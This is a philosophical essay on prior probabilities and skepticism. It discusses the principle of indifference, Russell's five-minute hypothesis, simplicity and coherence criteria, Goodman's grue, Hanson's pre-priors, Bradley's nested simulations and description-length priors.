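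There are 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit the three observations. Of these, 19¹⁵ turn 0 into 0, and the same number turn it into each of the other eighteen values. So if you began with equal credence in all functions, each answer still has a probability of 1/19, and you have learned nothing about 0 from your observations. Carnap's universe is the special case with two possible answers, F and not F.

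Experience cannot teach us which kinds of patterns to expect if all sequences of problems are equally probable. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem then applies again, with each whole problem you have solved counting as a single observation, so your past successes are no evidence about the next problem. The same difficulty arises for evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that determines its answers, in which only those that answer correctly each day survive. If the first generation is an even sample of all possible functions, those that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So natural selection can explain why our expectations suit the world only if simple or regular functions were overrepresented from the start.

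The theorem counts functions, so it implies that prediction is hopeless only if you also assume that every function is equally probable. Ebtekar and colleagues take it as a reason to start with a non-uniform prior.

In an appendix, Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to Boltzmann brains. Cosmologists usually see these as a problem for particular theories. If a theory implies that brains formed by chance vastly outnumber ordinary observers, then it seems you are almost certainly one of them, which would undermine your reasons for believing the theory. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the difficulty doesn't depend on cosmology. A Boltzmann brain's experiences are orderly for a moment and then become disordered. Someone with equal credence in every sequence of future experience must expect their own experiences to become disordered too, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains.

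Knowing all the laws of physics wouldn't help if you had equal credence in every detailed state the universe could be in. The overwhelming majority of these states look like heat death, in which everything has run down into uniform disorder, and the laws would never move your credences away from that. Ebtekar and colleagues then suppose that you also have a gigabyte of memory, much of it known to be blank, in which to record observations. You could now learn something, but your beliefs would never be more than a gigabyte away from heat death, which is far too little to assure you of any large-scale order around you.

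This is a convincing case against the even prior, but it may not solve the cosmologists' problem. That problem arises for people who already have a sensible prior and find that their best theory predicts many deceived observers. They need to decide how to divide credence among observers, rather than among worlds.

### Cubes, wine and infinitely many worlds

In a universe of three objects, equal credence in worlds is useless but well defined. With quantities that vary continuously, such as length, it isn't even well defined. Bas van Fraassen, in *Indifference*, a chapter of *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimeters. What is the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 centimeter? If you spread your credence evenly over lengths, it is 1/2. But the cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimeters, and those with edges shorter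 than 1 centimeter have faces smaller than 1 square centimeter, so spreading your credence evenly over areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes, which go up to 8 cubic centimeters, gives 1/8.

Assigning equal probability to individual worlds doesn't avoid this problem. There are infinitely many exact lengths, so an even spread gives each one a probability of zero. A useful answer requires measuring ranges of possibilities, and the result depends on whether we use length, area or volume. The same difficulty arises for the constants of physics, which are also continuous quantities.

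The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that symmetry could often determine which distribution to use. The choice of centimeters over inches shouldn't affect the answer, and the only kind of distribution that meets this condition gives equal credence to ranges with equal ratios, such as 1 to 10 and 10 to 100. Van Fraassen shows that this works for the cubes as long as the possible sizes don't extend down to zero. If the edge is between 1 and 3 centimeters, the probability that it is under 2 is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The probability that the area of a face is under 4 square centimeters is log 4 / log 9, which is the same number.

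Jaynes's method fails for a mixture of wine and water. Consider a glass that holds 10 cubic centimeters, with at least 1 of each liquid. If you apply Jaynes's distribution to the proportion of water, the probability that at least half the mixture is water is about 0.27. If you apply it to the ratio of wine to water, the probability is 0.5. Jaynes admitted that his method didn't resolve this case. Van Fraassen points out that calling the question incomplete until somebody specifies which quantity to treat evenly gives up the principle of indifference, whose purpose was to supply an answer when information is missing.

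Equal credence is a problem even when you can number the infinitely many possible worlds one by one. Their credences should total 1, but the total would be infinite if each world had the same positive credence, and zero if each had zero. You could abandon the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases add up, but then every world would have a credence of zero, and the ratio between any two worlds' credences would be undefined. You need those ratios to compare the worlds that remain after evidence rules out the others.

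So a prior over a numbered, infinite list of worlds has to favor some of them. Fewer than 1,000 worlds can each have a credence above 1/1,000. This limits the skeptic who keeps postponing the date on which everything turns to jam, because the probability of each date must approach zero as the dates grow more distant. But the argument doesn't show how much credence the jam worlds should have in total, or why they shouldn't come first on the list.

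### What survives of the principle

Few people conclude from all this that indifference is always a mistake. If all you know is that someone has a playing card in their pocket, the probability that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. Huemer considers a rival calculation that gives 1/6. The card is a three, a four or something else, so a four gets 1/3, and it is either a club or not, so a club gets 1/2. Nobody finds this persuasive, since "something else" covers 44 of the 52 cards. Indifference is reasonable here because you know how a deck is made up and the cards are on a par.

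Physics shows how much depends on such knowledge. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states. If the four ways of assigning particles to states are equally probable, the probability that both particles are in the first state is 1/4. If you count only how many particles are in each state, there are three possibilities, and the probability is 1/3. These are the same two methods as in Carnap's universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on probability, no known particles follow the first method, while photons follow the second. Electrons follow neither, because two of them can't share a state. Physicists couldn't have used the principle of indifference to work out which particles follow which method.

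Requiring only roughly equal credences wouldn't rescue the idea of counting worlds. If no world has more than twice the credence of any other, then no amount of evidence can raise your credence that the next object is F above 2/3. Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson have tried to derive the Principle of Indifference from the less controversial principle that your credence should match any objective chance you know. The blog post *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) disputes their derivation.

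Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Richard Jeffrey, reply that we never needed a neutral prior. They hold that your credences must obey the rules of probability and that you must update them on your evidence, but that reason doesn't require you to start with any particular credences. De Finetti also proved a theorem that makes equal credence in worlds look like a strong assumption. If you treat the objects in an endless series as interchangeable, your credences are the same as if each object had a fixed but unknown chance of being F, and you had spread your credence over the possible values of that chance. The rule of succession corresponds to spreading it evenly. Equal credence in worlds corresponds to being certain that the chance is exactly 1/2, so the skeptic who claims to assume nothing starts out certain about the chance.

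Less dogmatic people will come to agree about the chance as they observe more objects, whatever their starting points. Subjectivists often rely on this kind of agreement to explain why science isn't a matter of taste. But evidence can't produce agreement about whether history is ordinary or a copy that began five minutes ago. A subjectivist can tell the skeptic that nobody has to give all worlds equal credence. By the same standard, though, someone who starts out 99% confident in the five-minute world and always updates correctly has made no mistake.

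## What could make one world more credible than another

Someone who starts out 99% confident in the five-minute world has made a mistake only if that hypothesis deserves less credence before any evidence comes in. Since the hypothesis fits all the evidence, any reason to give it less credence would have to lie in its content or in the content of the worlds where it is true.

### Intrinsic probability

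A hypothesis's intrinsic probability is the probability it has because of its content, apart from any evidence. People easily confuse it with a prior. When the philosopher Paul Draper compared theism with naturalism, the view that nothing outside the natural world affects it, William Lane Craig objected that the two aren't equally probable given our general background knowledge. In The Secular Frontier's *Draft* (2019), a blogger replies that background knowledge affects the prior but not the intrinsic probability. A doctor's prior for flu changes from month to month, but its intrinsic probability would be the same even if nobody had ever caught flu.

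In *Draper's Reply to Welty* (2014), Draper mentions a colleague who can imagine matter producing minds, because he thinks he sees it happen, but can't imagine thought alone producing a physical object. Draper comments that what we see happen in nature is irrelevant to intrinsic probability. Opinion is irrelevant too, so if everyone became convinced that the world was five minutes old, the intrinsic probability of that hypothesis wouldn't change.

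In *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Calum Miller (2018) responds to the doubt that hypotheses have any such probability. He argues that most of us would give a claim a rough credence after weighing the evidence, and that Bayes' rule then commits us to a prior. If your odds on a claim are now 9 to 1, and your evidence has multiplied them by 3, they must have started at 3 to 1. Your evidence doesn't change the odds between the five-minute world and an ordinary history, so if they are now a billion to one against the five-minute world, they were the same at the start. Miller's argument shows that we all rely on such priors, but we still need a reason to think that some are better than others.

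### Swinburne on scope and simplicity

Most hypotheses get their priors from neighboring fields. If someone proposes that a planet circles a distant star, astronomers can draw on what they know about gravity and other planetary systems. The philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne observes that the more a hypothesis covers, the less there is outside it to judge it by. A theory of everything or a hypothesis about the whole of history has no neighboring field to draw on. In *Prior Probabilities in the Argument From Fine Tuning* (2005), he argues that the prior of such a hypothesis depends only on its scope and simplicity.

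The scope of a hypothesis is how much it covers and how precisely. The greater the scope, the more ways the hypothesis can be wrong. Miller calls scope the least controversial criterion because it follows from the rules of probability, under which "X and Y" can't be more probable than X alone. But scope can't help us choose between possible worlds, because each world settles every question and so they all have the same scope.

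Scope doesn't clearly count against recent creation either. "The world began five minutes ago" is a short claim and involves no earlier events. The copying hypothesis is more specific, because it adds that the world began with whatever records an ordinary history would have produced. But neither the copying hypothesis nor the ordinary hypothesis is part of the other, so the rule about X and Y doesn't rank them.

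Swinburne puts much more weight on simplicity. He counts a hypothesis as simple to the extent that it involves few things, few kinds of things, few properties, properties that are easy to observe, and few laws with simple mathematics. For example, he thinks we should prefer the hypothesis that a force weakens with the square of the distance to the hypothesis that it weakens with the distance raised to the power 2.00…01, with a hundred zeros, even if we could not measure the difference.

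His best argument is that we couldn't predict anything without a preference for simplicity. A rival to Newton's law of gravity could add a second term, multiplied by a constant that is zero until the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart, which they will do tomorrow. This rival fits every past observation as well as Newton's law does, and so do infinitely many others. If only fit with the data counted, any prediction about tomorrow would be as good as any other. The preference for simplicity also matters when scientists seem to rely on evidence alone. For example, astronomers infer a giant planet from monthly changes in a star's light by using Newton's theory, which they prefer to its rivals because it is simpler.

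This is a strong argument that we need some criterion besides fit, but a weaker one for Swinburne's particular list. He drew the list from cases in science, history and detective work, and thinks it only roughly correct. He also treats the preference for simplicity as basic, whereas Huemer and the philosopher Darren Bradley have tried to derive such a preference from other principles.

Unlike scope, simplicity applies to single worlds, because worlds differ in their contents and laws. It plainly favors a world where gravity stays the same over one where it changes tomorrow. Some items on Swinburne's list favor recent creation and others count against it. The five-minute world obeys the same laws as an ordinary one and has contained far fewer things, since it never had any dinosaurs or Roman emperors. But containing fewer things may not matter much. Miller notes that scientists try hard to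 reduce the number of fundamental kinds of things but readily accept billions of atoms that nobody will ever detect.

The five-minute world also has a much more complicated beginning. It would have to start with every fossil, archive and memory in place. Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, points out that the complex universe we see arose from a much simpler early universe. Swinburne (2012), in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, holds that we should look for the simplest combination of laws and initial conditions, which would favor an ordinary history. But he admits that we often have to weigh one kind of simplicity against another, and he has no general rule for doing so.

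A comment under Philosophical Disquisitions' *Draper on God and Evil (Part Two)* (2011) illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Psychological egoism, the view that people act only out of self-interest, involves just one kind of motive, but egoists have to suppose that people have more complicated beliefs about what their actions will bring them. The blogger advises anyone who calls an explanation simpler to state what it minimizes and why that should be minimized. A skeptic who minimizes past events and a believer in history who minimizes initial complexity could both claim to be following Swinburne.

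### Draper on modesty and coherence

In *Simplicity and natural theology* (2016), Draper argues that whatever is right about Swinburne's criterion follows from a deeper criterion of coherence. The Secular Frontier's *Potential Objections to Swinburne's Cosmological Argument* (2014) quotes his definitions. A hypothesis is modest to the extent that it asserts little beyond what we can know by rational intuition. It is coherent to the extent that the claims it entails support each other, judged only by what we know by rational intuition. Draper adds that, other things being equal, hypotheses that imply uniformity are more coherent than ones that imply variety, "either at a time or over time". On this view, the rival law of gravity is improbable because it makes nature vary, and the length of its equation only reflects that variation.

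Draper takes an example from the old dispute about whether light consists of particles or waves. If light is a wave, a small round object should have a bright spot in the middle of its shadow, and it does. A defender of particles could propose that light consists of particles carried by waves, which Draper calls "particle-ism plus". This fits the spot as well as the wave theory does, but it is less modest than either original theory. It is also less coherent, because it accounts for the spot only by moving toward the rival theory.

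Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that particle-ism plus also looks bad because someone obviously invented it to rescue the particle theory from an unwelcome fact. If that were the whole explanation, the fault would lie in how people came to propose the theory, not in its content. Swinburne would say that evidence has the same force whether we learn it before or after we think of the hypothesis. The blogger concedes that Draper's point about simplicity might survive if we ignored which came first.

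The copying hypothesis resembles particle-ism plus. If you knew only that the world began five minutes ago, you would have no reason to expect records that agree with each other. The skeptic gets the right result by adding that the records are those of an ordinary history, but this takes the prediction from the rival hypothesis without its explanation. The philosopher Robin Collins, in Internet Infidels' *Clarifying the Case for Cosmic Design* (2008), calls this defect "probabilistic tension", which occurs when one part of a hypothesis is very improbable given another. His example is a murder suspect whose fingerprints are on the weapon. The suspect's lawyer could propose that the suspect is innocent and that someone with almost identical prints touched the weapon. This hypothesis would lead us to expect the prints, but its second part is very improbable given the first.

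As with Huemer's perfect simulations, the improbability of the second part lowers the prior of the whole. But how improbable the second part is depends on what we should expect given the first, and that already depends on our priors. The same holds for Draper's coherence. In Carnap's universe of three objects, the claims that the first object is F and that the second is F support each other if you start with equal credence in each total number of Fs, since either claim then raises the probability of the other from 1/2 to 2/3. If you start with equal credence in each world, neither claim affects the probability of the other, and a world where everything is F is no more coherent than any other. So Draper can't derive a preference for uniformity just from the idea that parts should support each other. He has to add it, as he does when he ranks uniformity above variety. Draper planned a paper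 that would use his theory to answer a problem of induction that he believed evolution creates for naturalists, and that he thought was much more serious than Hume's.

Modesty, like scope, applies only to hypotheses, but coherence also applies to single worlds. It counts directly against the jam world, which is one way until tomorrow and another way afterward. It counts less directly against the five-minute world, which has been uniform for as long as it has existed. The records in that world fit together badly, as when a certificate and a cousin's memory agree about a wedding that never took place.

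Draper also has a method for comparing hypotheses when neither is part of the other. He begins with two broad hypotheses that mirror each other. According to "source physicalism", the physical world came first and produced minds, while according to "source idealism", a mental world came first and produced matter. He judges them equally specific and coherent, and so equally probable. Theism as most believers understand it is a very specific version of source idealism, with a single mind that is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect, so he concludes that it is many times less probable than source physicalism. Wilson (2018), in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism*, argues that because of considerations about what is fundamental, the claim that the two broad hypotheses are equally probable needs more defense.

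To use this method against the skeptic, we could start from "the world is very old" and "the world is very new", and treat copying as a specific version of the new-world hypothesis. But the ordinary hypothesis is also a specific version of the old-world hypothesis, because an old world could have had a chaotic past. We would have to judge which one narrows its starting hypothesis more. Copying seems to, since a regular past leads us to expect records that agree, while a recent beginning does not.

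### Systematic unity

In *Skepticism and Wacky Priors*, Chappell includes "systematic unity" in his list of hopes but doesn't define it. A natural reading is that a world is unified to the extent that a few things in it explain the rest. In an ordinary world, one wedding explains why the certificate, the photographs and the cousin's memory agree, but in the five-minute world no event explains this.

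Unity differs from simplicity. Collins describes a universe with two particles and one law, that they move at a constant velocity relative to each other. It is far simpler than ours, but there is almost nothing in it to unify. He admires our universe because a few elegant laws govern an enormous variety of things. If unity makes a world more credible, we can prefer an ordinary world to one that began five minutes ago without having to prefer a nearly empty world to both.

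This criterion applies to single worlds, and of the candidates so far it counts most clearly against recent creation. A skeptic could restore some unity by adding a creator, as Gosse did, so that one act accounts for all the records. But Swinburne requires personal explanations to involve the fewest and simplest purposes, and a plan that includes every ruined castle and worn coat isn't simple unless the globe really has the life cycle that Gosse supposed.

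It is harder to say why a unified world should be more probable. Collins doesn't think it is. He treats the elegance of the laws as evidence of a designer, because that elegance would be very surprising if the universe existed without one. Someone who thinks orderly worlds are intrinsically more credible has less reason to be surprised, and so less reason to infer a designer.

Recent-creation worlds may be more credible in total than ordinary worlds, even if each is less credible than its ordinary counterpart. A hypothesis's credence is the sum of the credences of its worlds, and every ordinary world has many recent-creation copies, one for each moment at which it might have begun with its records already in place. If an ordinary world has a million copies, each a thousand times less credible than the original, the copies together are a thousand times more credible than the original. So a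 reason to favor ordinary worlds over recent creation has to make each copy less credible by a very large factor.

### Grue and natural properties

What counts as simple or uniform seems to depend on the language we use. Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" are equally short and fit the evidence equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones first examined in 2030 will be blue. With other invented words, you could predict that they will be red, or soft.

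An obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" includes a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman replied that this depends on which words you start with. Suppose something is "bleen" if it is blue and someone observes it before 2030, or if it is green and no one does. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if someone observes it before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would include a date.

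The skeptic can do the same with the past. Suppose a language has the word "gappened", which applies to an event if it took place after the creation or belongs to Gosse's unreal, prochronic past. In that language, one can state the five-minute hypothesis as "all of recorded history gappened", which is as short as the English sentence "all of recorded history happened".

Swinburne's requirement that properties be easy to observe gives him a reason to say that emeralds are green rather than grue. As Miller explains it, you can tell whether something is green by looking at it, but to tell whether it is grue you also need to know the time. The requirement doesn't help with "gappened". Nobody can tell by looking whether a past event really took place, so "happened" and "gappened" are equally hard to check.

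Many philosophers answer Goodman with a distinction David Lewis drew in 1983 between more and less natural properties. Some properties are more natural than others, according to Lewis, in the sense that sharing them makes things resemble each other. He had earlier thought that classes were all we needed to make sense of properties, and any collection of things, however odd, is a class. His *New Work for a Theory of Universals* considers the view that some things share more than membership in a class and literally have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts, for example, addition with "quus", an operation invented by Saul Kripke that gives the same result as addition if the sum is below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Addition is the more natural of the two.

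An example on Chappell's blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2008), is that two chairs resemble each other more than a chair resembles a cockroach, whatever words we use. A tribe that had only one word for "chair or cockroach" would have a worse language than ours in that respect. On this view, we should measure simplicity in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties, so simplicity doesn't depend on the speaker.

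It is less clear whether this solves Goodman's problem. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes the many uses Lewis made of naturalness after 1983, but the blog post *Naturalness and Projectibility* notes that solving Goodman's riddle is not among them. Its author guesses that Lewis either found the solution too obvious to repeat, since Anthony Quinton had already proposed it, or thought that it didn't work. One reason to doubt the solution is that emeralds could turn out to be grue even though green is the more natural property. Naturalness tells us which patterns are simple, but we still have to assume that simple patterns are more probable.

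If we do assume this, naturalness deals with "gappened" fairly well. Events that took place have something in common, but "gappened" lumps them together with events that never took place, which don't exist and so can't have anything in common with them. The skeptic's hypothesis is therefore more complicated than the ordinary one. How much more complicated is a separate question, which people try to settle with measures such as description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something.

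### If the right prior is a brute fact

Every candidate so far assumes something we have not derived from anything else, such as that simple, uniform or unified worlds are more probable. If we never find a deeper explanation, we are left with the brute fact and the lucky coincidence that worried Chappell, although he thought there may be worse things than dogmatism.

Robin Hanson makes the worry about luck precise in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite, because they started with different priors. Suppose Ann's prior for an infinite universe is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2. Hanson asks what Ann should have thought before she knew which prior she would get. He calls these imagined earlier credences her "pre-prior", and he requires that conditioning them on Ann getting 0.8 and Bob getting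 0.2 should yield her actual credence, 0.8. Conditioning them on the reverse assignment should yield 0.2. As *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* puts it, you should treat the details of your own creation like an update.

Now suppose the two priors were just as likely to have gone the other way round, whatever the size of the universe. Then Ann would learn nothing about the universe from finding out who got which, so her credence would have to be the same in both cases. But Hanson's rule requires it to be 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. To obey the rule, Ann has to believe she was more likely to get the 0.8 prior if the universe is infinite. If her pre-prior was evenly divided, she must think it was four times as likely. Nothing we know about genes supports this, since the rules of inheritance are the same for everyone and don't depend on the size of the universe. In Overcoming Bias'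 *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson sums up this belief as "my prior had special origins". He thinks the easy way to avoid it is for everyone to have the same prior.

Hanson's argument is aimed mainly at people who disagree, and few people disagree about the five-minute world. He also allows that a prior you share with the whole species through common genes may pass his test. But Chappell remarked, in the comments under *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), that the skeptical worry comes from the mere possibility of another view that seems just as coherent as your own, so actual disagreement isn't essential. The counter-inductivist's prior is such a view.

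If we try to meet Hanson's demand by explaining where our prior came from, we will probably appeal to evolution, which assumes a long past. In the five-minute world nothing evolved, and our prior appeared along with the fossils. The five-minute hypothesis therefore also explains our confidence in history, and we can reject its explanation only if we already trust our prior. Hanson's framework doesn't help, because it lets pre-priors differ from person to person and leaves open where they come from.

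Chappell's answer, as we saw, is that being lucky enough to escape having your reasoning scrambled gives you no reason to doubt that 2 + 2 = 4. He adds that a perfectly rational prior would endorse itself. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* develops this answer more fully, using an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers trained at Oxford tend to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, roughly those that hold by meaning alone and those that don't, while philosophers trained at Harvard tend to reject it. If an Oxford philosopher thinks the reasons against the distinction are just as good as the reasons for it, she should give up her belief. If she thinks the reasons favor the distinction, she should conclude she was lucky not to go to Harvard, just as she was lucky not to grow up among people who think the earth is flat.

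If we apply this to priors, the counter-inductivist can say the same about us. His prior endorses itself too, and if the right prior is a brute fact, we can't give the kind of reasons we give in arithmetic. Chappell may still be right that our prior is the rational one, but we would have no way to explain what makes it so.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, describes a case closer to this one. Fred's parents tossed a coin to choose between a liberal neighborhood and a conservative one, and Fred realizes that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have reached very different political views from essentially the same evidence. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, asks whether someone like Fred should become less confident. One reason to think so is that his views don't solely reflect his evidence, but the same is true of any prior about the five-minute world. If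 that were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the skeptic's even split between worlds along with our confidence in history.

### Several rational priors

The coincidence would be less surprising if many priors were rational. A commenter under *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* suggests that reasons sometimes don't single out one best view, so two incompatible beliefs may both be reasonable. Chappell thinks this sounds very odd. He says that if two views seem equally well supported, you should divide your credence between them, and "permissible to believe either" reduces to a credence of 0.5. The commenter answers that most people already have a belief when they come to a question, and want to know whether their reasons are good enough to keep it.

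Chappell's rule would be alarming if we applied it to priors. Suppose your prior for the five-minute world is one in a million and someone else's is 0.99. If the two were equally well supported, you would have to settle on about 0.5. To avoid this, you have to say that the other prior is less well supported, or that you may keep yours even if they are equally well supported.

A moderate version of the permissive view is more attractive. Perhaps reason allows a range of priors for the five-minute world, from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, but doesn't allow 0.99. That would explain why sensible people can differ about the exact penalty, and it would take less luck to land in the range than on a single point. But something would still have to set the limits of the range, and the candidates are again simplicity, coherence and unity.

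### Trusting memory by default

Another response is that we don't need a reason to trust perception and memory. Alvin Plantinga and other "Reformed epistemologists" hold that beliefs about the past are "properly basic". On this view, we get them directly from memory, a basic faculty of the mind, and they form part of the evidence by which we judge everything else. In terms of credences, this amounts to a prior on which your memories are probably accurate. That prior needn't seem arbitrary, because Chappell's traditional skeptic also trusts reasoning without argument, since any argument for it would itself involve reasoning. If she may do that, the skeptic needs to explain why memory is different.

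The main difficulty is deciding which beliefs to count as basic. Plantinga thinks that many beliefs about God are properly basic too, and come from a *sensus divinitatis*, or sense of the divine. In his Stanford article, Draper gives the reply open to an agnostic: unlike memory, this supposed sense works at most sporadically, many people seem to lack it, and we can easily explain the beliefs without it. These are reasonable grounds for treating the two differently, but they rely on what we have learned about people through perception and memory, so we can use them only after we have accepted perception and memory as sources of basic beliefs.

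Trust in memory also doesn't cover the future, so anyone who answers the skeptic this way needs a second default, which is to trust that unobserved things resemble observed ones.

Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, in effect adopts both. He gives negligible credence to a world that turns into plum jam tomorrow, and to one in which he is really Napoleon on a battlefield, having the experiences of a man typing in a café. He extends this to hypotheses on which his experiences are accurate but leave a great deal out, such as that the café is full of ectoplasmic angels that never interact with ordinary matter. He can't rule the angels out, but he doesn't take them seriously.

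Schwarz admits that this begs the question against someone who accepts such a scenario, and adds, "We shouldn't try to engage with a skeptic on their own ground." He has a point, because begging the question is a fault in an argument meant to persuade the other side, and nobody could persuade a person who starts out certain that memory is worthless. You can still ask what you should believe, but you can't do so from a neutral prior, since even the skeptic's equal credence in all worlds is a substantive assumption.

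Someone who is 99% confident in the five-minute world can make the same remark and refuse to argue on our terms. If one of us is unreasonable, it must be because of what we believe, not how we defend it, so Schwarz's position works best combined with a criterion such as simplicity or unity. He also calls the right credence "negligible" without giving a number. Whether the penalty is one in a thousand or one in 10³⁰ matters little when comparing one ordinary history with one copy, but it could be decisive if there are a million copies.

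## Putting a number on the recent-creation hypothesis

Even if an ordinary world is more credible than each of its recent-creation copies, the copies together could still outweigh it, so it matters how much less credible each copy is. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to estimate this in two ways. One is to count the things a theory posits and the number of theories like it. The other is to measure the length, in bits, of the shortest description of a world.

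### Two arguments for penalizing complexity

Scientists usually prefer theories that posit fewer things. In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) asks why such theories should be more likely to be true. He notes that citing the success of science may be circular, because we may need simplicity to judge which theories have succeeded. He also discusses two arguments about priors.

The boundary asymmetry argument starts from the fact that there is a simplest theory of anything but no most complex one, because a theory can't posit fewer than zero things but can always posit one more. Suppose we grade theories by complexity as 1, 2, 3 and so on. As with an infinite list of worlds, the probabilities of infinitely many grades must shrink toward zero. They could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Huemer notes that the mathematics only requires the probabilities to fall eventually, so grade 3 could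 be the most probable. But then we would have to ask what was special about grade 3, and a steady decline avoids that question.

The numerousness argument favors simple theories without assuming that the world is likely to be simple. The more things a theory posits, the more ways there are to fill in the details, so complex theories outnumber simple ones. Suppose there are three simple theories and five complex ones, and the truth is equally likely to be in either group. Each simple theory then has a probability of 1/6 and each complex one 1/10. Even if you thought the truth was 60% likely to be complex, each simple theory would have a probability of about 13% and each complex one 12%.

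Huemer doubts that these arguments extend to philosophical disputes, such as whether the mind is physical. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replies that they do. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, denies even the general claim that a simpler theory is more probable, other things being equal. The recent-creation hypothesis is about the past, so it is more like the scientific cases than the dispute about minds is.

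### Bradley's layers of deception

Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, takes both arguments for granted and asks how much they help against the skeptic. To apply them, he grades skeptical scenarios by complexity, using simulations inside simulations. At level 1 there is a single universe, and nobody ever builds a convincing simulation. At level 2 a scientist builds one, and the people in it take it for the real world. At level 3 those people build a simulation of their own, and so on without end.

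Other deceptions can be stacked in the same way, as when someone dreams of having a dream. Even chance fluctuations can have layers. A whole laboratory might form by chance, containing a scientist who wrongly thinks he has a past, along with a brain in a vat that is wrong about both itself and him.

Bradley assumes for simplicity that only people inside simulations are deceived, so nobody is deceived at level 1. Boundary asymmetry then makes level 1 the most probable level. Numerousness reduces the probability of each scenario at the higher levels, because an extra universe raises more questions, such as whether anyone intends the deception and what the apparent world is made of. Even if we ask only whether Newton's laws hold in each universe, one universe gives two possibilities and two universes give four. If levels 1 and 2 were equally probable, each possibility at level 1 would then be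 twice as probable as each at level 2.

Bradley concludes that the ordinary hypothesis is more probable than each of its rivals, but not more probable than all of them together. Numerousness can't change this, because it only divides a level's probability among more scenarios. Boundary asymmetry could, but it doesn't determine how fast the probabilities fall from one level to the next. Suppose each level is *r* times as probable as the one before, where *r* is less than 1. Level 1 then has a probability of 1 − *r*, and the other levels together have *r*. If *r* is 1/2, level 1 is as probable as all the others combined. If *r* is 0.9, the deceptive levels have 90% of the probability, and if it is 0.001, they have 0.1%.

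Bradley thinks that the deceptive levels together are more probable than level 1, and suggests that the drop from level 1 to level 2 is vanishingly small because there are infinitely many levels. This doesn't follow, since probabilities can fall as steeply as you like across infinitely many levels. A level 2 world also contains people who aren't deceived, so the probability that you are deceived is lower than the total probability of the deceptive levels. But Bradley is right that these arguments provide little protection against skepticism by themselves, because they don't show that *r* is small.

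### Reichenbach's cube

Bradley also uses the two arguments to explain why we like to trace matching events to a single cause. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined all of humanity living inside a cube with walls of white cloth. The sun casts the shadows of birds outside onto the ceiling, and mirrors cast a second set of shadows onto one of the walls. The people can't see or hear the birds, but they could notice that the two sets of shadows move together and infer that something outside causes both.

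Reichenbach justified inferences like this with the principle that correlated events have a common cause, which is false as a universal rule. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for centuries, presumably without a common cause. Bradley suggests that we merely prefer common causes, and that the two arguments explain why. There could be any number of things outside the cube, so by boundary asymmetry one is more probable than two. If we ask whether each thing is alive, one thing gives two possibilities and two things give four, so by numerousness each possibility with one thing is more probable than each possibility with two.

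The matching shadows matter because a single bird could easily cast two shadows that move together, but would need a complicated mechanism to cast two that don't. This explanation doesn't rely on the match being an unlikely coincidence. Any particular pair of paths is as unlikely as any other, just as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is as likely to win a lottery as any other six numbers.

In an ordinary world, the wedding is like the bird, and the certificate and the cousin's memory are like its shadows. Bradley's argument favors one wedding over two unrelated events that happened to leave matching records. But in the five-minute world, the records have no causes in the past. If we count events, the argument favors the five-minute world, because zero is fewer than one.

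Bradley's layers don't help either. He says skeptical scenarios are numerous because they posit "the apparent universe and more besides", but Russell's scenario leaves out most of the past. The world could have begun at many different moments, which makes each recent-creation scenario improbable but doesn't reduce their total probability. To penalize recent creation, we need a measure that counts the complexity of the world's initial state as well as the number of things in the world.

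### Description length

Description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something, is called Kolmogorov complexity in computer science. In *A Lower Bound on the Probability of Skeptical Scenarios*, the blogger Gabriel Wu gives the example of a string of 29 *a*'s followed by a *b*. A short program can print it by repeating *a* 29 times and adding *b*. For thirty characters of gibberish, no program is much shorter than one that writes out the whole string.

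To turn lengths into probabilities, we can give a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight. If every string of bits were a program, the 2ⁿ strings of each length *n* would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The usual solution is to allow only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of a longer one. The weights then add up to at most 1. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind, often called the universal prior, in 1964. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* covers the mathematics.

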